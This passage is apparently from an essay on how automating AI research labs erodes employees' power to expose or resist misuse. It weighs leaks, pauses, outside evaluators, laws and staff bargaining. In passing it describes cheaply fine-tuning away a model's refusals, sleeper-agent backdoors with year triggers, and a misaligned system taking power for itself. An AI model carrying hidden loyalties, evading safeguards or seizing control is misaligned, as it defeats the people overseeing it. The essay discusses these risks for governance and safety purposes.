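A walkout by 400 people would cut research by 40 percent at 80 percent automation, but would have no effect at 90 percent. A walkout by everyone would still stop the lab at 98 percent, so small groups lose their leverage long before the whole workforce does. This would hurt safety campaigners, since most protests at labs have involved a minority of the staff. If the lab kept only the 100 people it needed, each of them would have leverage again, but its leaders could choose the most loyal and pay them extremely well.

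Employees can report only the wrongdoing they know about, though one witness may be enough. They could suddenly lose this power over a particular project if executives gave the work only to AI agents. This could happen while thousands of people still worked elsewhere in the lab, and they might not notice the change.

All of this assumes that AI keeps improving. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios of gradual disempowerment, including Kulveit and colleagues', for assuming uninterrupted technological progress. If automation stalled at 90 percent, a large enough group of researchers could keep its leverage for many years.

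### What could improve if labs needed fewer people

Employees who can expose a conspiracy can also leak information that should stay secret, such as a way to remove a model's safeguards against helping to make biological weapons. If each person who knows such a secret has a 1 percent chance of leaking it in a year, the chance of at least one leak that year is 63 percent with 100 people and about 5 percent with five. If a lab's methods were stored only in its AI systems, rivals also couldn't obtain them by hiring its researchers, though they might try to steal the models.

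Automation would make pausing research easier in some ways. A lab that stops training today has to keep paying its researchers, who may leave for a lab that is still training. AI agents wouldn't resign. They would also stop working when the lab switched off their chips, whereas people can keep having ideas. A limit on chips would slow an automated lab more than one that relies on people.

But outsiders would find it harder to tell whether the lab had paused. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Israel's Dimona nuclear plant, gave a British newspaper photographs and details of the country's secret weapons programme. An automated lab that broke a promise to pause might have no such witness.

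Competition for staff can also make labs safer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He has an obvious reason to praise Anthropic's influence, but the mechanism is plausible, and it would disappear if labs stopped recruiting.

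### Models that refuse illegitimate orders

If AI systems replace employees, developers could train them to refuse requests that a good employee would refuse. Anthropic tries to do this in the constitution it published in January 2026, which describes how its Claude models should think and behave. The constitution compares Claude to a soldier who won't fire on peaceful protesters or an employee who won't break competition law. The technology writer Doug Belshaw notes that Claude is meant to refuse such requests even when they come from Anthropic.

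Anthropic counts an illegitimate seizure of power by its employees, or by the company, among the most catastrophic outcomes. If some people at Anthropic try to bypass its official procedures for training or controlling Claude, Claude should no longer treat them as having authority over it. It may object and decline to help, but it may not lie, sabotage work or try to escape, and it must let people with proper authority shut it down. Anthropic sets these limits because Claude's values might be wrong without Claude or anyone else knowing.

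A model may fail to restrain a lab's leaders because they control its training. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) used one graphics chip and less than $200 to remove nearly all of the refusals from a version of Meta's Llama 2 model. A lab's executives could have the same done to a copy of their best model. They could also rewrite the model's constitution. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Mowshowitz thinks it is too early to make that document hard to amend, because it is an early draft that Anthropic will need to correct. Claude's constitution also covers only Anthropic's general-access models, so a specialised internal model might follow different rules.

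An executive who wants an AI to cooperate can also keep asking. A model that refuses 99 percent of the time has a 63 percent chance of agreeing at least once in 100 independent attempts. Each additional employee the executive asks might report the request, but a model may not remember earlier requests. A lab could reduce this problem by logging every request and sending the refusals to someone outside the executive's control.

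A model's secret loyalties would be harder to find. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want labs to audit models for hidden loyalties, write rules against helping with coups, and share powerful capabilities among several institutions so that no small group has sole access to them.

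A leader with no human helpers would also depend on AI. In the online discussion of *AI-Enabled Coups*, one participant argued that somebody who used AI to seize power would have to trust it and couldn't easily use people to control it. A misaligned system could then take power for itself. That risk gives a cautious leader a selfish reason to keep human staff, but it wouldn't sway a leader who is reckless or sure the system is loyal.

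### Evaluators inside the labs

In September 2026, Amodei proposed that every frontier lab give a team of outsiders ongoing access similar to an employee's. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) says the team would check whether the lab keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how the lab trains its models. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its rivals, and *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the access would be permanent. Embedded evaluators have since started work, and in November Amodei made them one of five principles for a future law.

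Outside evaluators could do some of what employees now do as witnesses. They don't depend on the lab for a career, and automation doesn't make them redundant. But they can't stop a project by refusing to work on it, and there are very few of them. METR's team at Anthropic was tiny, and the company decided how much of its evidence the public could see.

Amodei cites banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. Even there, supervisors may not be told everything they need to know. About 65 federal examiners were working at JPMorgan Chase in 2012 when its London traders lost more than $6 billion on bets whose size and risk the bank had not fully disclosed to the examiners. Bank supervisors can at least order a bank to change its practices, while a lab's evaluators have only the powers that the lab or the law gives them.

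Labs disagree about the power to block a model. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI's proposed 2026 framework wouldn't let an evaluator block a release, and a developer could proceed once a deadline had passed. The institute also found that OpenAI had described how federal law would override state law in much more detail than how to measure danger. Anthropic's framework, from June, includes the authority to block risky models and evaluators with no financial ties to the developer. It also proposes a system for rating and assigning evaluators so that labs can't pick the most lenient one, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

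### Legal duties

California and New York already require frontier developers to publish a safety framework and reports on the risks of their models, as Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes. These laws mostly make labs disclose what they do. The penalties are also small for such rich companies. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53, an amount Anthropic earned about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Shareholder lawsuits over a false statement could cost the company much more.

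Disclosure laws rely on someone inside the company to notice when a published report is false. SB 53 protects certain employees who speak up, but an AI agent is not an employee, so this protection would cover nobody at a lab without human safety staff. Legislators could require labs to keep qualified people in certain jobs, as aviation law requires pilots, or to let a regulator question the models directly.

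Amodei wants binding rules like those of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American agency that certifies aircraft. But the FAA relies heavily on company staff. It let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and two of the planes crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people. A regulator of automated labs would have to employ far more of its own experts, or use AI systems that the labs hadn't built.

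Federal law may change soon. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that legislation has largely stalled under the Republicans, but Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation and could veto a bill. Until a law passes, labs can ignore their own leaders' advice. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) contrasts Amodei's call for a slowdown with METR's finding, published two months later, that Anthropic had sped up.

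### What staff could win while labs still need them

For now, researchers are in a strong bargaining position. Curi reported in October that any deal the labs made with the government or each other would have to satisfy their top scientists. Researchers could use that position to win rules that outlast it, but promises alone won't be enough. Google's staff won a pledge against AI weapons, and the company eventually dropped it.

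Economists call this a commitment problem. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson used it in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000) to explain why European elites gave more people the vote in the 19th century. Facing unrest, the elites could have promised to share their wealth, but everyone knew they could break the promise once the unrest passed. The vote gave poorer citizens power they would keep. By the same reasoning, researchers should ask for changes in who makes decisions, and make sure somebody other than the executives can enforce those changes.

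For example, they could ask that any change to the rules for training internal models require approval from directors whom the executives don't choose. They could also ask for complete records of what executives tell those models to do, with copies sent to outside evaluators. Labs could require two people from separate teams to approve any change to a model's training, as the US Air Force requires two people to be present around nuclear weapons. These measures would cost a lab little money but would slow it down somewhat and make some secrets harder to keep.

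Staff could enforce some of these rules even after losing their jobs, because many would still be shareholders. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. If such a company is listed, Delaware law lets anyone who holds at least $2 million of its stock sue the directors for failing to do this. The average Anthropic employee's holding was worth more than 20 times that at the IPO price, although much of it had not yet vested. However, the law protects directors who make an informed decision in which they have no personal interest, so former employees would probably win only if the directors had clearly ignored the company's purpose or broken a specific rule in its charter.
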